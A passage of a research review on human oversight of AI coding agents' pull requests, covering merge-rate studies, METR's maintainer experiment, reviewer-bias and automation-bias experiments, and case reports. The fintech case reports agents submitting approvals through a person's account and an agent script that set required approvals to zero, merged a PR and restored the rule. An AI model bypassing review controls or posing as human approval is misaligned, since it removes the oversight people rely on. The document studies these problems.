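For all four kinds, agents left less of their work without a check, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points, which is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The difference for connections between parts wasn't statistically significant.

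This result depends heavily on how people and agents present their PRs. For example, a linked issue counts as a stated requirement. Popescu and colleagues found one in about half of Copilot's PRs but 8% of human PRs, since people often start Copilot by assigning it an issue. Adjusting for linked issues, included tests and PR size reduced VeeReview's gaps by 34% to 60%. The remaining gap for unit tests, which were assessed by a fixed rule instead of a language model, could have been zero.

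The tool also failed the researchers' accuracy check, which required at least 80% agreement with human labels. Agreement ranged from 4% to 60%, depending on the kind of work. The two people who provided the labels barely agreed with each other (κ = 0.154), so the failure doesn't show how inaccurate the tool was. VeeReview gives no good reason to think that agent PRs contain less evidence of checking than human ones, but it can't show that they contain more.

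### Does more review lead to fewer defects?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closest to an answer for agent PRs because they compared recorded review with later fixes. The PRs that later needed a fix had less recorded review activity and spent slightly less time under review. On its own, this suggests that more review prevents defects.

The pattern reversed within repositories. Among PRs that changed the same number of files in the same project, one with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Time under review made no detectable difference.

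More review probably didn't cause these defects. Difficult changes get more comments, need more attempts and are more likely to contain a fault that reviewers miss. The overall pattern may be misleading too, since Codex PRs receive little recorded review and had the highest rate of verified fixes (5.5%, compared with 3.5% for Copilot). Neither comparison shows how many defects review prevented.

A better study would need to compare PRs whose review differed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the change. A project could randomly assign a second reviewer to some agent PRs. Researchers could also compare how defects changed in projects that started requiring independent approval with how they changed in similar projects that kept their old rules. They would have to exclude steering comments and account for any change in the kinds of PRs people submit.

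A study that relied on later fixes to measure faults would need about 5,300 merged PRs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the fix rate from 4% to 3%. Testing the code directly would find more faults per PR, including unreported ones, and blind assessments by maintainers could catch design problems that tests miss.

Researchers could also run the same new tests on the first version of each PR and on the merged version. A fault that appears only in the first version was removed before the merge, and the comments, CI results and commits in between might show whether a human reviewer had found it. Review missed any fault that appears in both versions. For Codex, this comparison would not detect faults that the developer had corrected before opening the PR.

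## Experiments on how reviewers judge AI-written code

In public records, it is hard to tell whether a judgment reflects the code, the reviewer or the selection of PRs. Experimenters can hold some of these factors constant. If people review the same code with randomly assigned labels, any systematic difference in their ratings must come from the label. If the experimenters plant the defects, they also know what a careful reviewer should have found.

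### Maintainers and patches that pass the tests

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept code that passes SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. A model receives the project as it was before the issue was fixed and writes a patch, and automated tests check whether the patch solves the issue.

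METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues, along with 47 patches that people had written for these issues and that the projects had merged. METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects and didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason.

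METR's counts for the individual models add up to 265 AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 seem to be failing patches that METR included to check whether the tests were too strict. Maintainers disagreed with the tests on only one of the 27 issues those 31 patches covered, so METR treated every failing patch as one that maintainers would reject.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, or about 32 of 47. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. The average gap between the test score and maintainer acceptance was 34.9 percentage points before this scaling and 24.2 points after it. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages:

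| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, divided by 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches | 57.7% | 22.8% | 33.5% |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Among AI patches that passed the tests, maintainers thus accepted about 40%, or 58% after scaling.

The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty. The baseline's 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Scaling by those endpoints instead of 68% would give a gap of about 15 or 29 points, so the gap is real but its size is fairly uncertain.

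The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so their figures partly reflect how strict one person was. METR found weaker evidence that maintainer acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. For models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which could easily be chance.

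### Reasons for refusing, and limits of the study

Maintainers could choose between three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low for the project. Many rejections were for basic functional errors and not just style, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Across the later Claude models, the number of patches whose only problem was quality rose and then fell. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

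The functional errors are the most relevant to oversight because they suggest that people who read a patch can find faults that automated tests miss. METR reports the maintainers' judgments and didn't run further tests to confirm them, but other evidence makes such faults plausible. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), 18.6% of 14,446 agent patches that had passed the same benchmark's tests failed a stricter set.

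Several features of METR's study made it harder or easier for the AI patches than ordinary review would be:

- Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, while the human patches were the versions that projects had finally merged.
- The maintainers had no CI, although METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests.
- METR removed leftover debugging files and asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favored the agents.
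- Maintainers may have recognized some human patches or guessed the source from the style.

Seeing several patches for the same issue didn't make the maintainers noticeably stricter or more lenient (p = 0.67). METR suggests that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The nearest follow-up with newer models is a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote down in advance what would stop them from merging a solution to each task. Tests and language models then apply these criteria. In one task, the model had to route every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for the first line of each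 long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would have applied only to the first lines.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on a harder version of the benchmark. These scores don't measure how often maintainers would merge the code, because a solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion and otherwise earns partial credit for quality. The tasks are much larger than METR's, where the average human patch changed about 17 lines. Cognition also sells a coding agent. The results suggest that current models still often miss maintainers' standards on hard tasks, but they can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed.

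### How noisy is a merge decision?

The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches, even though their own projects had merged all of them. This finding may matter more than the result about AI for studies of public records, because those studies mainly judge whether code was acceptable by whether it was merged.

Maintainers usually didn't think the patches they refused were bad. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they put about 85% of the patches at 80% or higher. The disagreement was mostly about whether the last details were good enough.

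Some of the 32% may come from changed standards, since the issues were old, or from missing context, since the maintainers couldn't rely on CI. A different person may also have merged the patch originally. METR didn't ask anyone to judge the same patch twice, so the study can't separate one maintainer's inconsistency from differences between maintainers. The 32% is therefore a high estimate of how often one person would reverse their own decision, but a reasonable guide to how much a decision depends on who makes it and when.

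Reviewers also err by accepting flawed code. *Merged, Not Measured* found merged performance fixes that brought no measurable speed-up. It also found no link between whether a fix came with a test and whether the project merged it. When Cognition's team audited merged solutions, it found missed edge cases and, in one, a security vulnerability.

These errors make agents look more alike than they are. Let q be the share of an agent's PRs that are good, a the chance that a maintainer accepts a good one, and b the chance that they accept a bad one. Then

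merge rate = q · a + (1 − q) · b

Suppose a is 0.68, as for METR's human patches, and b is 0.20, an invented value. An agent with 80% good PRs would have a merge rate of 58.4%, and one with 60% would have 48.8%. The 20-point difference in good PRs becomes a 9.6-point difference in merge rates, because the formula multiplies it by a − b. More data would reduce chance variation in the merge rates but not this shrinkage.

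Maintainers also differ in a and b, so an agent's merge rate depends partly on how lenient the maintainers are in the projects it submits to, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' project-adjusted rates suggest.

### What a label changes

METR hid the source of each patch, while other experimenters have shown reviewers the same code with different labels. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment. In late 2025, 447 engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four short pieces of code, for 1,788 reviews in total. Three of the pieces contained a total of eight seeded bugs, and the fourth had none.

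Each piece of code came with a fictional author, either a Level 1 or a Principal engineer. The commit message ended with a sentence stating whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so every piece of code appeared with every combination.

Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.03 standard deviations (95% interval −0.13 to +0.06). The author's seniority label did affect ratings of the same code, with reviewers rating Principal authors 0.18 standard deviations more competent than Level 1 authors and their code as better, more readable and more secure.

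Butler and colleagues found that neither label changed the number of inline comments. They didn't count how many seeded bugs people caught, so the experiment doesn't show whether either label affected bug detection.

Butler and colleagues think AI disclosure made no difference because AI use was ordinary for these engineers, 97.8% of whom used it to write code. They cite an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, which found a penalty for AI-assisted authors that came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Job titles differ from AI disclosure because a reviewer who knows little else about an author may treat rank as a sign of skill.

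The way the experiment presented the labels may also explain part of the result. The author's title appeared at the top of the page beside the name and photo, while AI use was mentioned in one sentence of the commit message. After each review, participants had to give the author's level before they answered questions about quality. Nothing drew their attention to AI use in the same way. Some did notice it, since 28 of 238 written remarks on AI-labeled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But Butler and colleagues didn't check how many others had read the sentence.

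Even taken at face value, the finding is about a named colleague who used AI as a tool and was responsible for the code. Reviewers may respond differently to an agent's own PR. In a 2020 brain-imaging study that Butler and colleagues describe, software engineers rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-written, though language models wrote little code at the time. The Microsoft result fits with how rarely people give distrust of AI as their reason for closing a PR. It fits less well with *Plausible Is Not Enough*, in which most practitioners reported lower initial trust in AI-written PRs, but people may distrust such code in general without rating a particular example lower.

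Labels can also change how people read code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People wrote all of the code, but the researchers labeled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool. The labeled segments varied between participants, so the researchers could compare how long people looked at the same lines with and without the label.

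Participants looked at labeled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds for a six-line segment that took about 15 seconds without it, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line segment. The difference was negligible for very short segments. However, the jumps between the points where participants' eyes rested didn't change in length. Short jumps are a sign of reading line by line and long ones of skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labeled code without reading it more thoroughly, although several participants believed they had been more thorough.

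The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used it. Some compared the code with the prompt to check whether the tool had followed it. Some of the extra time may therefore come from having a specification to check against rather than from suspicion of AI. Participants might also have spent longer on a colleague's code if it had come with a similar note.

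Participants also disagreed about what to look for. Twenty said they judged all the code by the same standards, and the other 12 changed their criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for poor style, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A team that relies on one reviewer could miss either kind of problem, depending on how much that person trusts AI.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but, like Butler and colleagues, didn't measure how many faults people found. So neither experiment shows whether reviewers catch more or fewer bugs when they believe AI wrote the code.

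### When an AI review comes first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports and to stop looking for what it missed. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested for it in 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. The researchers planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small programs and analyzed 72 reviews, 24 for each of three conditions.

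In one condition, developers reviewed a program without help. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review but told participants it was automated, to simulate a much better tool.

| Average per review | No AI review | ChatGPT review first | Complete review first |
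|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they received | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues in total but found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the additional issues that ChatGPT suggested as less severe than the planted ones, so the AI review mostly added minor points. Neither ChatGPT's review nor the complete review saved time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code.

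ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had found half of the rest, the total would have been 42 + 0.5 × 58 = 71%. They ended at 50%, only 8 percentage points above ChatGPT's reviews alone. They may have stopped searching, or ChatGPT may have found mostly the easy issues that developers would have caught anyway.

The locations of the comments support the first explanation. Developers without help commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371 and tended to stay near the lines it had flagged. A respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI reviewer in industry, worried that people would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

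The experiment is too small to settle how much harm this does. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on finding a planted issue was almost zero, but the 95% interval ranges from halving the odds to doubling them. The AI reviews also contained no planted false claims, so the experiment doesn't show how readily developers would accept such claims. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own, which would let it add findings without directing the person's search.

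GPT-4 is far behind current models, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still relies on this experiment for how AI reviews affect people. Better AI reviewers would help with the issues they find, but they might also give people more reason to stop searching. Shen and colleagues judged 55 of 90 agent patches to be wrong, though all 90 had passed the benchmark's tests. When three Claude 5.5 models reviewed the patches, they accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones at every setting. The true failure rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 the original issue may not have required what the stricter test checked. Even so, a person who looks only where such a reviewer points would probably miss some serious faults.

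### How the experiments compare with public records

METR's maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed tests, while projects merged 76.8% of the closed agent PRs in the detailed subset of the public AIDev dataset. The rates aren't directly comparable because METR counted a request for changes as a refusal, but in a real project the author can make the changes and still get the PR merged.

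The results are closer when we compare only agent PRs merged without revision, which made up 46% in Watanabe and colleagues' data on Claude Code and 40% in METR's experiment. For human code, METR's rate is higher, 68% compared with 53%, as expected, since its reviewers saw patches that had already been through review. The agent rates may be similar partly by luck, because developers chose which Claude Code PRs to submit and many probably merged their own. Still, the similarity suggests that revision accounts for much of the difference between the two kinds of study.

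The experiments can't measure how often people review agent code, because everyone in an experiment has agreed to review. Most of the agent PRs that Duma and colleagues studied had no recorded review. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly, and few open-source reviewers have such an incentive. Khojah and colleagues' participants sat in front of an eye tracker, so their attention was probably closer to reviewers' best than to their usual level.

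An artificial setting can also lower attention. At Microsoft, some participants left no comments even on code with seeded bugs, so partway through the study Butler and colleagues began requiring at least one comment. The engineers could enter a prize draw, but the bugs could not harm a real product. The experiments are therefore better evidence about differences between conditions than about how carefully people review in general. The sessions were also too short to show how attention changes after months of reviewing mostly harmless agent PRs.

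A more realistic experiment would place seeded faults in a team's normal review queue, with the team's prior consent and a safeguard against deploying the faulty code. Researchers could randomly label each change as the work of an agent or a colleague and measure whether the label affects how many faults reviewers catch. They could also test Tufano and colleagues' suggestion on ordinary work by randomizing whether reviewers see an AI review before or after doing their own. Faults in changes that nobody opened would count as missed, so the result would reflect both how often people review changes and how well they review them.

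## Case reports, surveys and practitioners' accounts

People who work on a project know things that its public record leaves out, such as why they closed a PR, who really decided to approve one, and how much of the diff they read before deciding. In 2026, two engineering teams published detailed accounts of working with coding agents, and researchers surveyed practitioners about how they judge AI-written PRs. Insiders have reasons to describe their own work favorably, so their explanations are most convincing where counts from the public record support them.

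### Copilot in dotnet/runtime

The dotnet/runtime repository contains the core of .NET, a platform that millions of developers use to build software. In March 2026, Microsoft published .NET engineer Stephen Toub's account of ten months of using Copilot's agent in the repository. People with maintainer rights had requested all 878 of the agent's PRs.

| Author | PRs | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open | Merge rate, excluding open PRs |
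|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% |
| Community contributors | 1,411 | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% |
| Copilot | 878 | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% |
| Bots | 810 | 666 | 109 | 35 | 85.9% |

These groups did different work. Toub notes that maintainers gave Copilot more limited tasks and kept those that needed judgment for themselves. Copilot's merge rate also includes 56 closed PRs that changed no lines, usually because somebody dropped the task early or the agent found nothing left to fix. Without them, the rate would be 73.1%.

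The team later reverted 3 of the 535 merged Copilot PRs (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%). With only three reverts, Copilot's true rate could be between about 0.1% and 1.6%.

Toub's main lesson is that preparation matters more than the model. At first, Copilot couldn't download the packages it needed to build .NET, so it submitted code it had never compiled. Maintainers merged 38.1% of its PRs from before the first fixes to this setup and 69% of later ones. But the first figure covers at most 24 PRs, all from May 2025. In the following months, the models also improved and maintainers learned which tasks to assign, so it's unclear from these rates how much of the gain came from preparation.

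### How closely the maintainers reviewed

Copilot's PRs in dotnet/runtime received far more visible attention than most agent PRs. Only 62 of the merged PRs (about 12%) had no human comment, compared with 84% of the agent PRs that Duma and colleagues studied. The median Copilot PR took about two days to merge, and only 14 merged within an hour. In Russo's analysis, over half of the merged PRs merged within six minutes. Codex's large share of the PRs in those two studies explains part of the difference.

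Merged Copilot PRs averaged 16.5 comments, compared with 12.4 for human PRs. Toub takes this as a sign that maintainers were genuinely reviewing the agent's work. However, the totals include comments by bots and the agent's own replies. Toub had an AI model sort the human comments on merged Copilot PRs by type, and the categories add up to 5,083 comments, or 9.5 per PR, so software wrote about 7 of the 16.5. Toub gives no such breakdown for human PRs, which also receive comments from an AI reviewer, so it's unclear from the totals which group received more human scrutiny.

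About 45% of the human comments suggested specific code changes, 8% were commands to CI, and 2% questioned the agent's approach. Toub describes the suggestions as steering, but many also assess the code.

A long thread isn't always a sign of careful review. One early PR, about Unicode on iOS, drew more than a hundred comments as outsiders came to mock the agent, and the discussion was eventually locked.

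Commits are better evidence that people engaged with the code, because anyone who corrected the agent's code must have read at least part of it. People pushed their own commits to 52% of merged Copilot PRs, whereas only 10% of merged human PRs had commits from anyone besides the author. Some of these commits may only have brought a branch up to date.

The amount of review also varied between Microsoft projects. Some dotnet/runtime engineers also worked on a newer .NET library for connecting AI models to other software, but Copilot PRs there received 0.37 review comments per 100 changed lines, about a tenth of the 3.73 in dotnet/runtime. The library is much smaller and mostly implements a written specification, so reviewers may have had less to question.

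Tests need particular attention, because test code made up about two thirds of the lines added to dotnet/runtime in merged Copilot PRs. Toub warns that the agent can write tests that treat an existing bug as correct behavior. Such a test passes CI, and a later fix for the bug then looks like a mistake.

### Has review become the bottleneck?

In January 2026, Toub opened nine Copilot PRs from a phone during a flight. Toub estimates that changes this complex need at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review each, so a few hours of light work left colleagues with five to nine hours of reviewing. A week later, three of the PRs were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't reached them despite reminders. Toub concludes that "the bottleneck has moved" from writing code to reviewing it.

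One flight is limited evidence, but other figures support the same conclusion. Ten people wrote 61% of the comments on Copilot PRs, and Toub and one other of the ten gave 36% of the human feedback. The largest group of closed PRs, 112 of 253, consists of abandoned drafts, which the repository closes automatically after 30 days without activity. Toub says nobody had reviewed them in time. But many of the 56 PRs without any changes probably belong to this group, so the number of finished changes that went unread may be much smaller than 112.

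Toub doesn't report how long finished PRs waited for a reviewer, or how many hours anyone spent reviewing. Evidence that the waits grew as Copilot opened more PRs would make the case stronger.

### Closed pull requests that were still useful

One issue that Toub assigned to Copilot proposed that .NET reject certain odd search patterns, such as "^*", which it had always accepted. Copilot made the change cleanly but had to rewrite existing tests to make them pass. Toub realized from those edits that the tests recorded a deliberate decision to accept the patterns, and closed both the PR and the issue.

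This PR counts as a failure in a merge rate, although the agent had done what the issue asked and the review had kept an unwanted change out of .NET. Toub estimates that finding out by hand that the change was unwanted would have taken several hours. In another case, Copilot wrote several hundred lines to test an idea for faster text searches. Measurements showed the idea wasn't worth adopting, so that PR was closed too.

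Toub had Claude Opus 4.6 sort all 253 closed PRs by reason:

- 112 were abandoned or closed automatically as drafts
- 41 took a wrong approach
- 32 gave way to another PR
- 20 proposed a design the team rejected
- 20 were useful explorations
- 28 had other reasons, such as CI problems or an issue that somebody had already fixed

Toub argues that 46 of these closures delivered value and counts them as successes, which raises Copilot's rate from 67.9% to 73.7%. This scoring is generous to the agent. Toub reports no human check of the model's sorting and doesn't rescore human PRs the same way. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, and Toub was one of the agent's two heaviest users in the repository. Toub openly reports failures, including a merge rate of 42% in the first month, so the commercial interest raises more concern about the interpretations than the counts.

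### Approvals at a fintech startup

Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The engineering team is Manji and two engineers, who work with many Claude Code sessions. The agents have no GitHub accounts and use those of the three people. Manji studied the 786 PRs that the team merged between July and October 2026, using GitHub's records and saved transcripts of the agent sessions on Manji's machine.

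The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change. Its merge rule required passing tests and an approval from an account other than the author's. The team enforced the rule without exceptions from 3 October, and all 263 merges into the main branch from then on satisfied it, not counting those from dependency bots.

For 71 of them, however, the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change also carried an agent's mark. Agents had therefore both worked on the code and submitted the approval, while GitHub showed one person approving another's work.

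Sometimes Manji made the decision and an agent passed it on, and sometimes Manji left the decision to the agent. Manji kept no record of who decided in each case. The transcripts show only that an agent issued the command, so even someone with full access couldn't tell who made the decision.

The engineers' approvals raise a similar problem. The two engineers rated how strongly they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built PRs. One answered 3 out of 5 and the other 4. The first uses agents to read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks whether the agents' findings are right. The second looks at the agent's tests and watches for needless complexity. Both said review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One of them had found a test that failed in three of five local runs even though CI had passed. This evidence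 comes from only two people, and their manager asked the questions.

An approval can also be conditional, even though GitHub records it as an ordinary approval. The first engineer approved two PRs on the understanding that a further fix would be made, and both merged without it.

Reviewers requested changes on 2.7% of merged PRs (12 of 442) before the team began working under the rule in late September, and on 5.2% (18 of 344) afterwards. This increase isn't strong evidence of stricter review, because a difference of this size could be chance (p ≈ 0.07) and many more PRs had a reviewer by then. Excluding dependency bots, a second account approved 127 of 391 earlier merges and 314 of 332 later ones. If all the change requests had been on PRs with a second-account approval, the rate among those PRs would have fallen from about 9% to 6%.

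Manji's account also had permission to change the merge rule, so the agents could change it too. On 29 September, in the rule's first days, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one PR and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of people, and letting only people change the rule.

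The study also shows that a search for explicit marks can miss most agent PRs. Manji links 657 of the PRs to agents, but only 229 carried such a mark. For most of the rest, Manji relied on knowing that agents opened nearly all the PRs from that account, and the transcripts confirmed that agents had opened 330 of the 342 that Manji could check.

### What reviewers say they require

Two papers from October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough*, report on how reviewers treat AI-written PRs. They have the same researchers, recruitment methods and sample, so they almost certainly describe one questionnaire and count as one piece of evidence. Rahman and colleagues invited people who had reviewed PRs in AIDev's projects or worked on other established open-source projects, and advertised on LinkedIn. They kept 239 of 261 responses, from 31 countries. About half of the respondents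 had reviewed more than 40 AI-written PRs.

Of these respondents, 77.8% said they had more PRs to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter described low-effort AI PRs from newcomers as a major problem.

The questionnaire also asked the same people about human and AI-written PRs. The first four rows below assume that CI has passed.

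| Response | Human PRs | AI-written PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to accept a documentation update without more explanation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Same, for refactoring that shouldn't change behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Same, for a performance change | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Same, for security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
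| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents selected about three ways of verifying difficult logic for both AI-written and human-written code, but the mix differed. For AI-written code, more of them ran or inspected the tests (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human code), and far fewer were willing to take the reasoning or output on trust. Rahman and colleagues point out that reviewers can run tests more often while relying on them less. A reviewer may use an agent's tests to explore a change without accepting them as proof, since the tests may be based on the same mistaken assumptions as the code.

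For AI-written PRs, 29.3% of respondents gave uncertainty about who would take responsibility for the change as a reason to pause, compared with 14.6% for human-written PRs. When asked what they most wanted to see up front, 33.9% chose a statement that the submitter could explain and maintain the change if it was AI-written, compared with 16.3% if it was human-written.

The size of these differences is uncertain. The question about human PRs always came first, which may have encouraged people to answer the one about AI PRs differently, and the questions about accepting changes emphasized explanation more in the AI version. The response rate was under 7% even if every response came from the 3,873 email addresses that the researchers collected, and people with strong views on AI-written PRs may have been more willing to reply.

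More importantly, respondents were predicting their own behavior. Only 12.1% said they would probably accept an AI-written performance change without more explanation, yet *Merged, Not Measured* found that 15% of the agent performance fixes that projects merged included a measurement. Reviewers may have asked for an explanation elsewhere or accepted one without numbers, and the two studies cover different people. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat the survey as a description of ordinary practice.

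### How projects respond to unwanted AI pull requests

Some projects have turned such expectations into written rules. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found AI policies in 118 repositories, out of the 1,000 most popular on GitHub according to Rahman and colleagues. Of these policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions and 22% discourage them. Seventy-four percent require a person to be involved, and 51% require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

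A later and larger study by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli found that a similar share (48.8%) required disclosure, but there was no common convention for what to disclose. Quick closure was the most common measure against unwanted AI PRs, followed by banning users and barring agents that work without a person. Half of the separate policy files the researchers tracked had already changed since their creation, for example to tighten quality controls or make a person accountable for the contribution.

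Individual reviewers say they are more lenient than these rules. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55.6% of respondents would first ask a newcomer who submitted a suspected low-effort AI PR to show that they understood the change. Only 12.6% would close PRs that looked like unedited AI output. Reviewers may want to sound welcoming in a survey. The difference may also arise because the projects that write such rules receive the most unwanted PRs.

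Strict handling could also affect newcomers who do careful work. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Either tougher maintainers or worse submissions could explain the difference.

AI policies can also change the records researchers rely on. Chen and colleagues found more disclosure of AI use in projects with an explicit AI policy. A project could appear to receive more agent PRs after adopting a policy just because more contributors label them. Comparisons before and after a policy would need to separate better labeling from a real increase in agent use.

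### A theory built from practitioners' writing

Agarwal and colleagues looked for explanations in what practitioners write about code review, after finding that some conclusions from their own mining study depended on how they defined independent review. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, and had an AI model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100 that dealt with code review. They then combined these claims by hand into a causal model with 26 factors and 67 relationships.

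The theory's central claim is that AI doesn't by itself make software better or worse. The effect depends on review, and in particular on how skilled the reviewers are and how the team organizes their work. Three of the causal paths bear directly on oversight:

- Agents produce more code, each reviewer has more to get through, people read less closely, and they catch fewer faults.
- Agents' code looks clean and professional, reviewers relax and read less closely, and they catch fewer faults.
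- People who read less closely come to understand the project less well, which makes their later reviews less effective.

These paths need different remedies. If workload is the problem, limiting the number of open PRs should help. If polish is the problem, a reviewer with only one PR would still miss faults in code that looks good, and deliberate suspicion would help more. The third path forms a loop, so the damage could continue after the workload fell, because reviewers would already have lost some of the knowledge they need.

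Agarwal and colleagues present all of this as hypotheses to test. The size of their sample shows that these beliefs are widespread, but not that they are true. People who write publicly about AI tend to be early users with strong opinions, and some of the documents may themselves be AI-generated. Others may be meant to sell a product. For example, one quoted claim is that the commercial AI reviewer CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs.

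Researchers could distinguish between the first two paths by giving reviewers changes with the same planted faults, while varying how many changes they have to review and how polished the code and descriptions look. Testing the third path would take longer, because researchers would have to follow a team for months and measure how well its members still understood their own project.

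## Training methods that learn from pull requests and reviews

The pull request records that researchers study for signs of human oversight are also used to train coding agents and AI reviewers. Most published training methods use the code that projects merged, and far fewer use reviewers' comments on it.

### What a review record offers a learner

A PR can leave six kinds of evidence for a model to learn from, listed here from least to most informative:

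1. The merge decision gives one yes or no for the whole change. It is an unreliable verdict on the code, since *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found clear agent failures in only 35.7% of rejections.
2. The final diff shows code that a project accepted, but not the failed attempts before it or the other solutions that would have worked.
3. A request for changes marks one version as not ready. Paired with the version that the project later merged, it gives a worse and a better answer to the same task.
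4. A comment tied to a line locates a problem and often explains it, though it may also be a question or a matter of taste.
5. The revision that answered the comment shows what fixing the problem meant in code.
6. A reviewer's own corrective commit shows what the reviewer wanted, without the author's interpretation in between.

Comments on specific lines are more informative than merge decisions, but they are rarer. Every closed PR has a merge decision, while fewer than a tenth of the agent PRs in AIDev's detailed subset have line comments.

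Researchers mainly use three training techniques. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on inputs paired with the outputs it should produce, such as a bug report and its merged fix, so that those outputs become more likely. The model learns to imitate good examples but does not learn what makes an answer bad.

A reward model is a separate model trained on past decisions to predict a score, such as how likely a maintainer is to merge a change. It can then score new work that nobody has reviewed.

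In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes its own attempts, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a reward model, test runs or a fixed formula. RL can teach a model what to avoid, but it also reinforces any trick that raises the score without improving the work, a problem called reward hacking.

### Imitating merged pull requests

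Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, started with 16.4 million PRs from 274,000 repositories and kept about 2 million. They prepared the data in five steps:

1. They discarded PRs that bots had opened, PRs that projects hadn't merged, and PRs that changed no source code in any of 12 programming languages.
2. They added the text of linked issues, because a PR description often says little more than "Fixes #123".
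3. They rewrote each diff as search-and-replace blocks, which give a passage to find in the old file and the text to put in its place. Ordinary diffs depend on line numbers, which models easily get wrong.
4. They applied the blocks to the old code and kept the PR only if the result matched the merged code exactly. This left 3.05 million PRs.
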